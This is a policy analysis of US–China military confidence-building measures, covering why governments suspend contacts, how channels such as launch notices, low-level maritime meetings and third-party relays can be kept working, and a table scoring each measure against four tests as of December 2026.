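Measures that succeed can also have harmful effects. Lowy Institute's *Shifting waters* finds that Chinese forces began taking fewer tactical risks as Beijing came to accept confidence-building measures, but that the calmer conditions also made it easier for China to build islands in the South China Sea. An American admiral and a Philippine fisherman might therefore judge the same measure differently.

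Researchers have not settled these problems. SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) compared the two regions and offered a preliminary look at the risks, but left a systematic assessment of whether the mechanisms work for later.

### Suspension as a weapon

Beijing has repeatedly cut contacts to punish acts it opposes, as it did in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and in July 2024 over arms sales to the island. Washington has done the same, restricting military contacts after the EP-3 collision, and the laboratory exchanges ended amid American accusations of spying. A 2014 law barred American military cooperation with Russia because of Ukraine, but the two navies still met in 2016 and 2017 to review the 1972 agreement.

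Suspending a channel puts both sides at risk, but it tempts leaders because it is public, easy to reverse and does no immediate harm. If each month brings a 1 percent chance (an invented figure) of an incident that needs a working channel, a 20-month break like the one in the maritime meetings carries an 18 percent chance of at least one. A leader can reasonably expect to get through one such break without an incident, but is less likely to do so if breaks happen every few years.

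China's suspension of talks probably doesn't achieve much. Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan and flying patrols throughout the freeze of 2022 and 2023. But Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of going to Taipei. China's missile launches in August 2022 probably influenced that choice more than its cancelled meetings did, but Beijing may believe that both worked. Beijing also seems to gain more from withholding talks when American officials ask for them more eagerly.

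### Keeping measures running

Automatic technical notices are the easiest measure to keep going. If a duty officer sends a launch notice unless ordered not to, a government has to deliberately stop it, and few politicians will bother to do that over routine technical data. Russia kept exchanging launch notices with the United States even after it stopped implementing New START. But a leader who does want to stop the notices can do so with one order, and the method works only for facts that fit on a form, not for explanations of nuclear policy.

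A written promise to keep lines open would make it politically harder to close them. The U.S. Naval Institute article argues that the rank of the parties matters. Gorshkov and Warner signed the 1972 agreement on behalf of their national leaders, while the Chinese accords are between defence ministries, and Beijing has ordered its ministry to break off contacts that the ministry had agreed to. An agreement between the two presidents might be harder to ignore. A text can also give officials who want to keep talking a legal reason to do so, as Cifrino's argument did in 1980. That argument persuaded people in Washington, though, and there is no similar case from Beijing. The promise should at least require 30 days' notice before either side suspends a channel, which would give both sides time to calm down.

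A government that has cut off contact can still receive messages through a third party without publicly reversing its decision. Switzerland has long carried messages between Washington and Tehran this way. Singapore might do the same for the United States and China after a collision at sea or an AI incident. But the relay would learn any secrets in the message, and it would add hours to delivery, which is too slow for a missile warning. These limits make a relay better as a backup to direct contact than as a replacement for it.

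Regular low-level meetings have the best record. Officers who meet twice a year about ship handling attract little attention, and there are signs that Beijing now treats such meetings differently, since it suspended nuclear talks in July 2024 but the maritime meetings continued. This is weak evidence because it is a single case from a period when relations were otherwise recovering. The Americans in 1980 had also left themselves something less important to cancel, so they dropped the sightseeing and kept the meeting. Governments that need to show anger could similarly send a more junior delegation or skip the dinner.

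Low-level work depends on privacy, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge. American staff once stamped papers for the annual review "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", and a Soviet admiral could admit a fault because no newspaper would print it. Now either side may publish a video of a close pass within days. The two militaries could keep individual cases private and jointly publish yearly totals of encounters, complaints and resolved complaints. This would avoid embarrassing individual pilots and provide most of the information needed for the third test.

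### Scoring the other measures

The table applies the four tests to the remaining US–China measures, as of early December 2026. For a pledge, "used" means that a government has put it into orders or rules. A measure marked "evidence missing" may still be working where outsiders cannot see it. "Untested" means that no occasion has arisen to test the measure.

| Measure | Used? | In time? | Changed behaviour? | Survived a rupture? |
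|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis lines | Partly: mostly for calls arranged in advance | No: eight days to arrange the January 2021 call | Evidence missing: Milley's calls may have calmed Beijing | No: China refused a call after the 2023 balloon shootdown |
| Launch notices | Partly: China chose to give notice in 2024 and 2026 | Partly: a few hours at most in July 2026 | Evidence missing: neither military has said what it did with a notice | Untested: there is no standing arrangement to suspend |
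| Nuclear explanations | Partly: joint statements, and one round of talks in 2023 | No: private analysts revealed the silo fields first | No sign of it: China's buildup and Golden Dome both continue | No: China suspended the talks in July 2024 |
| Human-control pledges | Evidence missing: no published orders cite the 2024 statement | Evidence missing | Evidence missing: neither side was known to be planning automatic launch | Unclear: no joint text has renewed the 2024 statement since Biden left office |
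| AI incident channel | No known use | Untested | Untested | Untested |
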